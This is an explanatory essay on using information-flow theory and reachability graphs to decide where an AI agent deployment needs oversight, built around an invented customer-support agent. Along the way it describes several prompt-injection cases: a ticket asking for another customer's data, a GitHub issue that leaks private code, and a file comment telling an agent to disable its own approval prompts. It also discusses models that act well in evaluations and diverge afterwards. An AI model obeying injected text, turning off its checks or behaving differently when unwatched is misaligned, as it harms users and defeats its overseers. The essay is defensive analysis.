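# Using information-flow reachability to decide which parts of an AI agent deployment need oversight

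## The question and an example deployment

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The agent might look up a customer, read a web page, send an email or change code, and each result feeds into the next choice. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, describes agents as increasingly part of mission-critical environments. In May 2026, CISA and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released guidance on how to adopt them.

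Whoever runs an AI agent has to decide where a person, or a check that does not depend on the agent, should watch what it does. The agent's influence can extend well beyond the systems it writes to, which are the obvious places to watch. For example, a note it leaves in a database may feed a report that a manager acts on.

Information-flow theory began in the 1970s as a way to prove that secrets do not leak to people without clearance, and that data from an untrusted source does not corrupt a system that others rely on. Both proofs depend on whether information can pass from one place to another by any chain of steps. The same question applies to an agent. A *component* is any part of a deployment that can hold or act on information: a tool, a memory, a database, a service, another agent or a person. A source *influences* a component if changing what the source emits can change what the component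 receives or does. An *influence graph* has an arrow from one component to another wherever information may pass directly from the first to the second, and the *reachable set* of a source contains every component one can reach from it by following the arrows. If the graph includes every such arrow, a component outside the agent's reachable set needs no oversight on the agent's account.

Noninterference, the strictest form of the theory, forbids all influence. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) considers this too strong for agents, since a useful agent has to act on what it reads.

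### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works, and most agents follow the same pattern. The software first assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

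The model only emits text. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application around the model executes or refuses each requested call, so a check can always run before the call takes effect. The *planner* is the part of the agent that chooses the next call, usually the model together with its surrounding code.

A model's context is the text it receives at each step, which normally includes the whole conversation so far. A sentence from a web page that the agent opened at step three is still there when the agent writes an email at step ninety. Contexts have a maximum length, so when a Codex conversation grows too long, the software replaces it with a shorter substitute. The substitute is derived from the old text and can carry its influence forward. Many agents also have long-term memory, a store outside the context that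 they write to in one session and read from in another.

Agents increasingly connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its documentation compares to a USB-C port because it offers one standard way to connect to data sources, tools and ready-made workflows. The main MCP software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the announcement of the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP tool call is a short structured message containing a tool's name and its arguments, such as the tool "search" and the query "otters". Since July, the name also appears in the message's header, so a gateway between agent and tool can authorise calls by name without reading the message body. Checking an email's contents or recipient still requires reading the body. The specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lets the model choose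 which tools to call, and recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call.

### A support agent and its connections

An invented company uses an agent for customer support. The agent reads customers' tickets, searches the web, consults customer records and keeps a long-term memory of past cases. It answers customers by email, and when a ticket reveals a bug, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the company's code. Once the pull request is merged, a build server turns the updated code into a running program and passes it to production, the live system that customers use. Every night, a second agent reads the support agent's memory and writes a dashboard for managers. The company also has a payroll database, which appears to have no connection to these systems.

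| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Support agent | Customers' messages |
| Web pages | Support agent | Text of the pages it opens |
| Customer records | Support agent | Names, orders, account details |
| Long-term memory | Support agent | Notes on earlier cases |
| Support agent | Long-term memory | New notes |
| Support agent | Email | Replies to customers |
| Support agent | Pull requests | Proposed code |
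| Pull requests | Build server | Merged code |
| Build server | Production | The running program |
| Long-term memory | Reporting agent | Notes on all recent cases |
| Reporting agent | Dashboard | Figures and summaries |

The table has eleven arrows, and the support agent writes directly to only three components: memory, email and pull requests. The agent has no access to the dashboard, but information it writes to memory can reach the dashboard in two more steps. The table leaves out the customers who receive the emails and the managers who read the dashboard. They are components too, and a fuller graph would follow the information to them and beyond.

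### Prompt injection

Anyone can write a ticket, and this creates the best-known danger of such a deployment, prompt injection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines prompt injection as an agent obeying as an instruction something it was only meant to read. A customer of the invented company could end a complaint about a late parcel with a line telling the agent to attach another customer's record to its reply. The model receives that line in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions.

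Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service. The attacker opened an issue in a public repository, asking for information from a private repository to be posted as a comment. An agent working for a user with access to both repositories handled the issue and copied private data into the public one. The attacker needed no password or access to the agent, only a place to leave text where the agent would read it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) lists support tickets as one such place and a refund to an account the attacker chooses as one possible result.

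*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), attributes prompt injection to the fact that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this because database software can keep commands and data apart. The NCSC warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the same way, as Computer Weekly reported in *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* in December 2025. Developers can reduce the risk by training models to resist injected instructions and by filtering inputs, but neither method guarantees protection, so it is still worth asking how far a successful injection could spread.

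### What oversight can consist of, and what it costs

A person can approve a tool call before it runs. A monitor, human or automated, can follow the agent's activity and step in when something looks wrong. An auditor can read the logs afterwards. The company can also restrict the agent, for example by taking away the email tool or limiting it to addresses that already appear in a ticket. An *oversight point* is any place where a person or an independent check can inspect, approve or stop what passes through it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an "oversight layer" that combines two of these measures: a monitoring system that detects when an agent needs outside intervention, and an interface through which a person or another piece of trusted software can supply information or reject the action.

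Timing matters because nobody can recall an email once a customer has read it. An auditor can delete a false note from the memory the next morning, but by then the reporting agent may have copied it to the dashboard.

Having people approve every tool call would take too much time. Suppose the support agent handles 200 tickets a day and makes 20 tool calls for each. At 30 seconds per approval, the 4,000 approvals take more than 33 hours, about a full working day for four people, and most of that time goes to harmless lookups. Reviewers also stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when a coding agent showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command for approval, only 13.6% refused it. Mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for the testers, so people guarding their own systems may do somewhat better.

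An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic now runs one on every tool call by default for many of its users. Automated review of every call is therefore practical, at least for coding. However, Chan and colleagues note that capable monitors add to computing costs while cheaper ones catch less, and a check that misses one dangerous command in nine is a weak last line of defence for a production system. A check on a single call also doesn't cover how the result is used later. For example, a note that a customer was satisfied looks harmless when the support agent writes it to memory, but whether it matters depends on who reads the memory later. The influence graph contains that information.

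### Whose influence?

Two questions are easy to confuse because they concern the same agent and tools: what outsiders can influence *through* the agent, and what the agent *itself* can influence. For the first, the source is untrusted content, which here means the tickets and web pages. For the second, the source is the model's own output, regardless of why that output is harmful. *APPA* (2026) names hallucination and flawed reasoning alongside prompt injection as causes of unauthorised disclosure and destructive actions. Another possible cause is that training has left the model with goals its developers did not intend.

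The two questions have different answers once the company adds a defence to the support deployment. Until then they seem to have the same answer, because there is an arrow from the tickets to the agent, so an outsider can reach whatever the agent can. If the company rebuilds the agent so that the planner never sees the text of a ticket when it decides whether to open a pull request, an outsider can no longer reach production by that route. But the agent can still mistakenly open a pull request that deletes a security check, even if no ticket is hostile.

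Most published systems address the outsider and assume that the planner is not the adversary. Costa and colleagues trust the model, its instructions and the tool descriptions, and place the attacker in the data that tools fetch. They add that models make mistakes even when all the data is trustworthy, and that the consequences can be just as bad. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts the agent's reasoning inside the trust boundary. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), which covers attacks that plant false memories, assumes that the agent's core execution logic is benign. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* treats the model as an untrusted planner, but its adversary is still an outsider who controls text.

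The assumption is reasonable for someone whose main worry is hostile email, but it leaves out what *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the "agentic insider threat", an agent that acts against its operators' intentions because of how training shaped it. According to the survey, the usual classifications of attacks misplace this threat because it has no attacker. The survey also claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent, but this is true by definition, since the agent is defined as one that behaves well in every evaluation and diverges only afterwards. The argument does not establish how often real models fit that definition.

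Several designs from 2026 take up the second question. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) goes furthest and treats the model as a fully compromised or misaligned adversary. *Parallax* (2026) extends the same distrust to any further agents that the first one starts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes no assumption about the model's reasoning, so the model may misunderstand the task, follow an injected instruction or attempt anything else. These designs still require trust, but they move it from the model to a smaller piece of software that intercepts actions and checks them against a policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* states that its guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

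Microsoft's rule of thumb, which covers both questions, is that a model's mistake or an attacker's injection can make an agent do anything it can do in response to a user. This is the prudent assumption for a first look at a deployment, but it is too coarse for judging a particular defence, which may stop attacks but not mistakes.

### Sources, sinks and labels

Both questions need a *source*, where the tracked information enters, and a *sink*, where it could cause harm. In the support deployment, the sources for the question about outsiders are the tickets and the web pages, and the source for the question about the agent is its model's output. The sinks for both questions are email, production and the dashboard. A *consequential action* is a tool call whose effects matter enough that a policy must check it first. Sending an email and opening a pull request clearly qualify. Writing a note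 to memory also qualifies because of where the information can flow from there.

A graph shows where information may go in general. To decide about a particular email, the software needs a record of what went into it, so it attaches *labels* to data. A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records who may have influenced it. In the simplest version, data is labeled either secret or public, and either trusted or untrusted. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer version that uses sets of people.

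When an agent combines several pieces of data, a rule called the *join* determines the label of the result: derived data is as restricted as all its inputs together. Suppose the support agent drafts a reply from two documents. One is the record of a customer named Ana, which Ana and the support staff may read and which only the staff write. The other is a ticket that a customer named Ben wrote, and which Ben and the staff may read. The draft then gets these labels:

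- Readers: {Ana, staff} ∩ {Ben, staff} = {staff}
- Writers: {staff} ∪ {Ben} = {Ben, staff}

Combining the two documents shrinks the set of permitted readers and expands the set of possible writers. Before the agent sends the draft to Ben, a policy check finds that he is not a permitted reader, and the software blocks the email or asks a member of staff. The check works the same way whether Ben planted an instruction in his ticket or the agent mixed up two customers. If the agent instead used the same documents to write a pull request, a policy that accepts only code influenced by staff alone would block it, because the possible writers include an outsider.

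Integrity labels are much less useful when the model itself is the untrusted source. Every tool call comes from the model, so every call would be marked untrusted, and the mark would not show which calls need a check. The graph is still informative because it shows which components the agent's output can reach. Confidentiality labels remain more useful, because the code around the model attaches and checks them, and a misaligned model is no more able than an honest one to add Ben to the list of readers. It could still leak a secret through its choice of actions, and the labels that Costa and colleagues use do not prevent this.

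## Noninterference as the definition of out of reach

The company needs an exact definition of "out of reach" before it can prove that the payroll database is out of the support agent's reach. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave one in 1982 and called it noninterference. One part of a system does not interfere with another if deleting everything the first part did would not change what the second part observes. The version below follows Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992), which restates the definition in simpler notation and extends it.

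### Deleting the agent's actions

The definition treats the whole deployment as one state machine. Its state is everything stored in it, including memory notes, open pull requests and salaries. An action is one turn by one component, such as the agent writing a note or a clerk entering a salary. What the component writes on that turn can depend on what it has read. A run α is a sequence of actions from a starting state s₀, and run(s₀, α) is the state it ends in. obs(v, s) is everything component v can observe in state s.

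A policy lists which components may influence which. For a given component v, the *purge* function deletes from a run every action by a component that may not influence v. With ε for the empty run and a·α for action a followed by run α:

- purge(ε, v) = ε
- purge(a·α, v) = a·purge(α, v) if the component that performs a may influence v
- purge(a·α, v) = purge(α, v) otherwise

Noninterference holds if, for every component v and every run α,

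obs(v, run(s₀, α)) = obs(v, run(s₀, purge(α, v)))

Suppose the policy forbids the support agent from influencing payroll. In one run, a clerk enters a salary, the agent writes a note to memory and emails a customer, and the clerk requests the month's total. Purging this run for payroll leaves only the clerk's two actions. The agent does not interfere with payroll if the total is the same with and without the purge, in this run and every other possible run. Noninterference fails if even one rare combination of actions changes the total.

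Deletion also covers the case where the agent takes a different action rather than none. If payroll looks the same with email A as with no email, and the same with email B as with no email, then swapping A for B cannot affect payroll.

Older security models listed who may read and write what. Rushby objects that a system can satisfy such a list and still be obviously insecure, because the list does not define reading and writing. Noninterference is a condition on the system's behaviour, so the agent's lack of a payroll password is evidence for noninterference but does not establish it.

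The first applications of noninterference were military, where the actions of a user with access to secrets must not change what a user without clearance sees. But the formula contains only sources and observers, so it works equally well for integrity. Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* replaces "public" with "untainted" and "secret" with "tainted", and forbids flows from tainted to untainted. Oversight needs this integrity version, with the agent as the tainted source, to determine which components the agent does not affect.

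Purging removes actions but leaves the starting state, s₀, unchanged. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* introduces a companion property called nonleakage because noninterference concentrates on whether actions can be observed. If the company picks a starting state from a month after the agent went live, s₀ already includes that month's notes and purging will not remove them, so the starting state has to predate the agent's first action.

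### Why the absence of a path is enough

Because nobody can compare every possible run, Rushby's *unwinding conditions*, which build on later work by Goguen and Meseguer, apply to single steps instead. An influence graph meets those conditions if it is complete, with an arrow from u to v whenever u can alter some storage location that v can observe. Rushby also assumes that, under the software that enforces permissions, a component's output and any new values it writes depend only on locations it can observe, and that the component changes only locations it has permission to alter.

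Let R be the set of all components from which one can arrive at payroll by following arrows, including payroll itself. The support agent is not in R. Now compare an original run with a copy from which someone has deleted the agent's actions. The claim is that after each action, the two runs agree on every location that any member of R can observe. They agree at the start, because both begin in s₀. If they agree up to some point, there are two possibilities for the next action:

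- A component outside R acts. This could be the agent itself, whose action is missing from the copy, or the reporting agent, which may write different things in the two runs. Neither can alter a location that a member of R observes, since there would then be an arrow from it into R, and it would belong to R itself. The runs still agree.
- A component inside R acts. The action occurs in both runs, and the component observes the same values in both, so it writes the same values in both. The runs still agree.

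By induction they agree after any number of actions. Payroll is a member of R, so it observes the same thing in both runs, and the agent does not interfere with it. Rushby calls the conditions behind the two cases "locally respects" and "step consistent". A third condition, "output consistent", covers the last step from equal stored values to equal observations.

If we start at the agent and follow the support deployment's eleven arrows, we reach seven other components: memory, email, pull requests, the build server, production, the reporting agent and the dashboard. Payroll is not one of them, so it passes the test if the graph is complete.

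Completeness is hard to achieve, partly because components share resources. Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues (2013), in *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference*, note that trusted and untrusted components often run on the same hardware to save money. Even a shared processor cache can carry information between them. Smith gives a short program that appears to do the same amount of work whatever the value of a secret number. On one server, it took twice as long when the secret was zero, because of how the data fitted into the cache. If one component can time another's work, a complete graph needs an arrow for that too.

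Permissions and settings are also easy to forget. Rushby traces known leaks in an influential military model to its permission tables, which the model did not count as storage. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes a recent attack on GitHub Copilot, a coding agent, that exploited a similar gap. A comment in a source file instructed the agent to switch off its own approval prompts and then run a command. A graph that treated the approval setting as fixed would have omitted the arrow from the agent to the setting.

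### Paths that carry nothing

The converse is false: a path does not prove influence. Suppose the nightly payroll job still contains code from an abandoned bonus scheme:

```
cases = read(support_memory)
cases = 0
pay = salary + 10 * cases
```

The job reads the support agent's memory, so a path of two arrows leads from the agent to payroll. But the second line discards the value, so pay equals salary whatever the agent wrote. As long as the read cannot fail or delay the job, noninterference holds even though payroll is in the agent's reachable set.

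Drawing components too coarsely can have the same effect. Rushby describes a component B with two isolated halves, one of which receives information from A while the other sends information to C. The graph shows a path from A to C, but no information can flow along it. A database server that keeps tickets and salaries in strictly separate tables could be such a component. Splitting it into two components removes the false path if the separation is real.

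An extra arrow therefore wastes oversight, but a missing arrow can make a component look out of reach when it isn't. Suppose the clerk who runs payroll sets the support team's bonuses from figures on the dashboard. There is then a path of five arrows from the agent to memory, to the reporting agent, to the dashboard, to the clerk, to payroll. A graph of only the software connections would omit this path, and the company would leave payroll unwatched because of a proof that was valid for that graph but not for the actual deployment. It is usually better to include a doubtful arrow, but doing so can add a lot of oversight, because an arrow into a well-connected component also adds everything downstream of that component to the reachable set.

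No tool can remove all the false paths, and only those, for programs in general. For any program P that never touches the agent's notes, we can build a larger program that runs P and, if P finishes, copies the newest note into payroll. The agent influences payroll exactly when P finishes. A tool that could decide noninterference for every program could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

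For machines with finitely many states, Eggert and colleagues give algorithms that decide Goguen and Meseguer's property in polynomial time. *On the Decidability of Model-Checking Information Flow Properties* considers a family of conditions that can be used to build many versions of noninterference. These conditions are decidable for finite-state systems but undecidable for pushdown systems, which add an unlimited stack of the kind that recursive programs use. Real computers are finite, but their number of states limits how much this helps, since just 100 bits of storage has about 10³⁰ possible states. Following arrows, by contrast, takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and if the graph is complete, this method errs only on the side of caution.

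### Influence only through the reviewer

Production fails Goguen and Meseguer's test, because deleting a merged pull request would change the program that customers use. The company wants this kind of influence, since it is how the agent's bug fixes reach customers, but it does not want the agent to change production without going through the person who reviews and merges the code. This reviewer is also a component, located between the pull requests and the build server.

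The original definition offers only two policies for this case. Forbidding the agent from influencing production rules out even the fixes that the reviewer approved, while allowing it lets the agent deploy anything. Rushby discusses the same problem in an encryption device, where everything that enters on one side must pass through either the encryption unit or a bypass for message headers before it leaves on the other. The device's policy is *intransitive*, meaning that A may influence B and B may influence C, but A may not influence C directly.

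Goguen and Meseguer's first attempt to handle such policies was incorrect, according to Rushby, who credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory treatment. Their idea was to delete an action only if no later chain of permitted steps could have carried its effects to the observer. To find such chains, one works backwards from the end of the run, collecting a set of *sources*:

- sources(ε, v) = {v}
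- sources(a·α, v) is sources(α, v), plus the component that performs a if the policy lets it directly influence some member of sources(α, v)

The function *ipurge* (intransitive purge) keeps an action a in a·α only if the component that performs it is in sources(a·α, v). Noninterference for intransitive policies is the same equation as before, with *ipurge* in place of *purge*.

Suppose the agent opens pull request 1, the reviewer merges it, and the agent then opens pull request 2. The policy lets the agent influence the reviewer and the reviewer influence production (the pull-request queue and the build server only pass things along). Working backwards from production, ipurge deletes the opening of pull request 2 because no action by the reviewer follows it. It keeps the merge and the opening of pull request 1, which the merge follows. So production must behave as if pull request 2 did not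 exist.

In any run where the reviewer never acts, ipurge deletes everything the agent did, so production must behave as if there were no agent. The company's setup passes if only merged code reaches the build server. It fails if, for example, the server also runs tests on unmerged code while holding production credentials, because the unreviewed code in pull request 2 could then alter the live system.

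Rushby proved an unwinding theorem for the intransitive case and checked the proof by machine. The theorem implies that permissions can enforce such a policy. The system is secure if every location that one component can alter and another can observe corresponds to an arrow in the policy. To protect production, the company has to look for direct connections that bypass the reviewer.

The scope of the reviewer's approval also matters. Dongol compares two agents that need a user's approval before they send a message. For the first, the approval covers the next use of the sending tool, whatever the message contains. An injected instruction can then use up the approval to send private data, and the monitor will block the reply the user wanted. For the second, the approval covers one exact message, so an injected call goes through only if it would send that same message. Someone who can time the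 reply may still learn whether the private data matches the approved message. Pull requests raise the same issue. If an approval stays valid when the agent adds more code, and merging is automatic, the added code reaches production with no later action by the reviewer. Haigh and Young's definition correctly rejects this arrangement.

Their definition also has a flaw. Van der Meyden (2008), in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*, starts from the principle that anything a component knows about others should follow from the combined knowledge of the components that can affect it. Haigh and Young's definition allows violations of this principle when there are two separate routes. Suppose the company adds a second coding agent with its own reviewer. Each agent opens a pull request that changes the same setting, each reviewer merges one of them, and the build server keeps the value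 from whichever request opened first. The order of opening changes production, but the reviewers could not work out that order even by pooling what they know. The definition allows this because ipurge keeps both openings in their original order.

Eggert and colleagues analyse an abstract version of this example and TA-security, a stricter definition by van der Meyden that rejects the example. Under TA-security, an action passes on at most what the component performing it was permitted to know at the time, and an observer's view may depend only on what has reached it in this way. The order in which the two pull requests opened never reached either reviewer, so it must not affect production. TA-security is also decidable in polynomial time for finite-state machines.

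TA-security still lets a component pass on information that it was permitted to have but never saw. If the review tool hides long files by default and the reviewer merges a change without opening them, the hidden code reaches production through the reviewer without violating TA-security. It would violate TO-security, a stricter version that lets a component pass on only what it actually observed. TO-security is much closer to what most people mean by review, but Eggert and colleagues show that it is undecidable even for finite-state machines, so no general algorithm can check for it.

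None of these definitions requires the reviewer to decide well. Rushby mentions in a footnote that specifying what the intermediate components must do is a separate problem. In the encryption device, designers can make those components simple enough to verify, but they can't do the same with a person reading code. A reviewer who reads every line and approves all of it satisfies even TO-security. The many testers who approved a dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment would count as valid intermediaries. The theory can establish that all of the agent's influence on production passes through the reviewer, but how much the reviewer stops has to be measured.

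### When influence is the purpose

The agent emails customers without review. Those emails should depend on the customers' tickets, so noninterference is too strict a test here. Dongol's alternative, *relative integrity*, compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in what it reads. Anything the real agent does under an attacker's influence must be something the reference agent could also have done with the same trusted inputs and possibly different untrusted content.

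For example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, the payment satisfies relative integrity, because an invoice that named Mallory as payee would have had the same result. If the instruction is to pay Mallory an extra £1,000, the extra payment violates relative integrity, because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. The weakness in the first case is the task itself, which is to pay whoever the invoice names.

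This comparison requires a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. Dongol's work on relative security excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no reference agent to compare with. The support agent works this way, so the company would have to redesign it to use the test. An agent can also fail relative integrity for reasons unrelated to an attacker, such as when randomness in the model makes it misbehave in some runs but not others.

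### Models that sample

Randomness is also a problem for the original definition. A language model usually picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a probability distribution, so the dashboard might differ between two runs with identical inputs. Requiring single observations to be equal therefore no longer makes sense.

*Possibilistic noninterference* holds if the source cannot change which observations are possible, even if it changes how likely they are. Smith illustrates the weakness of this definition with an example from John McLean. Two processes write to the same public variable. One writes a secret number between 1 and 100, and the other writes a random number from the same range. A coin flip decides which goes first, and the later write replaces the earlier one. Every number from 1 to 100 is possible whatever the secret is, so the property holds. But the variable ends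 up equal to the secret with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/100 = 101/200, and to each other number with probability 1/200, so a single look at the variable reveals the secret about half the time.

This weakness is especially serious for language models. A model that samples from its full distribution gives every next word a probability above zero, so any text can follow any prompt. Suppose a hostile ticket raises the probability that the agent proposes deleting a security check from one in a billion to one in two. The set of possible pull requests has not changed, so the property holds, and the ticket counts as having no influence on production. Many deployments exclude the least likely words, which makes some texts impossible, but whether the property holds then depends on a sampling setting that has little to do with security.

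*Probabilistic noninterference* compares the probabilities themselves. Component v is out of the agent's reach if, for every run α and every possible observation o,

Pr[v observes o after α] = Pr[v observes o after α without the agent's actions]

The hostile ticket fails the corresponding test for tickets because it changes the probabilities. Payroll still passes if the graph is complete, and the earlier proof needs only one addition. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes an interpreter for agent programs that looks up each model response in a table. Once the table is fixed, the interpreter is deterministic, and filling in the table at random gives the same distribution of results as sampling during the run. We can likewise treat all the random choices in the support deployment as if they were made in advance. For each set of choices, the induction shows that the agent's actions don't affect payroll,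 so they don't affect the probabilities either. The components must draw their random numbers independently. If the agent and the payroll job shared a generator, each draw by the agent would change which number payroll got next, and the generator would need its own place in the graph.

The same method works for the reviewer. For each way of fixing the random choices, production must behave the same after a run as after the ipurged version of that run. As it did without randomness, production passes if all code goes through review and fails if some code can bypass it.

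*The LLMbda Calculus* proves a form of probabilistic noninterference for every program in its language, including agents that write and run their own code. The theorem is *termination-insensitive*, so it allows a source to affect whether a program finishes. It limits how much the distribution of results can differ between two inputs to the average of their probabilities of not finishing. If a program fails to finish in 2% of runs with one input and 4% with another, the two distributions can differ by at most three percentage points. This leak may be tolerable for a secret if an attacker cannot repeat the run many times. The theorem is less reassuring for integrity, because an agent that can stop a program from finishing can do damage without changing its results. For example, if a note in the support agent's memory makes the reporting agent hang every night, the managers will keep reading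 an outdated dashboard.

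## Drawing the influence graph and finding connections between tools

The proof that the support agent can't reach payroll holds only if the graph contains every arrow. The graph therefore has to record what each component *could* do. A description of how the deployment normally works would omit access that exists but that nobody uses.

### Building and searching the graph

The company can build the graph in five steps:

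1. List the components. These include agents, tools, databases, scheduled jobs, and the people who read, approve or copy information. Settings and permission tables belong on the list too, since an agent may be able to change them.
2. Find what the components share. For each file, table, queue or memory, draw an arrow to it from every component that can write to it, and an arrow from it to every component that can read it.
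3. Add communication links, such as messages between agents and calls to tools. Draw them in both directions unless something makes a reply impossible.
4. Add credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that give their holder access to something. If a component holds a credential or can read one, draw every arrow that the credential permits, even if the component has never used it.
5. Add network routes. If one machine can open a connection to another that requires no credential, draw arrows between them in both directions.

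A graph search then finds the reachable set. It starts with the components the agent has arrows to, adds the components those have arrows to, and repeats until there are no new ones to add. The search handles each component and each arrow at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to their total number. Even 10,000 components can have at most about 100 million arrows between them, which an ordinary computer can handle, and drawing the graph takes much longer than searching it.

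In the support deployment, the first round finds the memory, email and pull requests. The second finds the reporting agent, which reads the memory, and the build server, which receives merged code. The third finds the dashboard and production, and the fourth finds nothing new. Together, the rounds find the same seven components as before.

However, the table of eleven arrows is missing one that step 3 requires. It has an arrow from web pages to the agent but none from the agent to the web, because the company thinks of web search as a way to read. But in every search, the agent chooses text and sends it to a server that someone else runs. With the missing arrow added, the reachable set has eight components. The new arrow matters mainly for confidentiality, since the agent could disclose a customer's address in a query.

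The search can also follow the arrows in reverse. Starting from the dashboard, it reaches the reporting agent, the memory, the support agent and everything the support agent reads, including tickets. A stranger who writes a ticket can therefore influence a dashboard figure that managers rely on.

### A credential on the build server

Suppose an engineer discovers that the build server holds a credential for the payroll database. The server also builds the company's payroll software, and it uses the credential to change the database's layout when a new version requires it. Step 4 adds an arrow from the build server to payroll. A new search reaches payroll in its third round, through pull requests and the build server, and the reachable set grows to nine.

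The support agent has no access to payroll and never receives the payroll credential. But a build server runs instructions in the code it builds, such as tests and setup scripts. Unless the server isolates jobs from each other, a change to the support software can include instructions that use the payroll credential. Since tickets influence the agent, the graph also has a four-arrow path from any customer to payroll.

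As with production, the agent has a path to payroll that bypasses the reviewer if the build server ever runs unmerged code while the credential is available. The company needs to check whether this can happen before it decides what to do.

The new arrow also adds anything that payroll influences, such as the bank that pays the salaries, to the reachable set. A credential that can change a database can usually read it too, which adds an arrow from payroll to the build server. Salary data could then travel through the build server to production, where customers might see it.

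To find such credentials, the company can start from the payroll database's list of accounts with write permission and trace who holds the credentials for each one. This is more reliable than searching every machine for passwords and keys, because the list covers every working credential, even if some copies are in places nobody thought to search.

### Rights that a component could acquire

So far the graph has been based on fixed permissions. Many companies keep their permission files alongside their code, so a merged pull request could give the agent a right it lacks today. Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that determining which rights a component could acquire is harder than determining which rights it has.

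Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied this problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might act on, and a set of rights in each cell. Each command checks the table for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. They asked whether some sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it.

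Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every set of commands. They constructed commands that imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Rows of the table stand for positions in the machine's memory, and rights stand for the symbols stored there. The commands grant the right in question only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could predict how rights spread could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which is impossible.

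The proof depends on commands that can create new rows without limit. If the rows and columns are fixed, there are only finitely many possible tables, and an algorithm could in principle check them all. Agents that can start further agents create new rows, so the general result applies to them unless something limits how they start other agents.

A practical graph avoids the problem by over-approximating, which means including everything that might be possible and accepting some false paths. Whenever the search reaches a component that can grant rights, the company adds every arrow those rights would permit and searches again, ignoring any conditions on the grant and the chance that someone will later revoke it. It also treats all the agents that one agent could start as a single component with every permission any of them could have. This fixes the number of components, which limits the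 number of arrows, so the process must eventually stop.

The reachable set can be too large to be informative. If the build server applies permission files that cover the whole company, it can grant any right to anyone, so the agent's reachable set becomes the whole company. This is a reasonable warning about the permission files, but it doesn't help in choosing between other places to watch.

Ignoring the order of events also creates false paths. If the company erased the support agent's memory every evening before the reporting agent ran, no note could reach the dashboard, but the path would remain in the graph. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes a finer analysis that tracks what an agent has already established. In its example, an agent should not be able to issue a refund until it has confirmed that the order exists, the customer has returned the item and the amount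 is allowed. The analysis would over-approximate the set of states the agent could be in and flag any path on which a refund becomes possible before all three checks are complete. This removes some false paths, but someone has to write down what each action requires.

### Leaving out small connections

Another way to keep a graph manageable is to leave out connections that seem unimportant, as Parisel does in an influence graph of agents. Two agents have a resource meeting if one can write to something that the other can read, and a communication meeting if they can exchange messages directly. Parisel treats communication as two-way because even an agent that only hands out tasks will read the results, which may contain a prompt injection.

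These meetings closely match steps 2 and 3 above, but a meeting alone does not produce an arrow. The two agents' permissions must also be far enough apart in the organisation. Parisel arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, and defines the distance between two different resources a and b as

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, and F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that reflects how sensitive they are. The distance from a resource to itself is zero. The *influence potential* Φ of one agent on another is the largest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read. For a communication meeting, Φ is the largest distance between any of their permissions. The graph contains an arrow if the agents have a meeting and Φ is at least θ, a threshold the company chooses.

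The calculation is practical for most companies. With n agents and at most m permissions each, drawing the graph takes up to n(n − 1)m² comparisons, or about 25 million for 100 agents with 50 permissions each. Finding what each agent can reach takes time proportional to n³ at worst.

A graph that leaves out arrows below a threshold can't prove that something is unreachable. In Parisel's example, one agent decides whether to release something, and a second agent reads that exact decision from a queue. Everything the first agent can write and everything the second can read belongs to the same part of the finance division, so the potential is only about 0.014. The threshold is about 0.219, so the graph has no arrow between the two agents even though the decision passes from one to the other.

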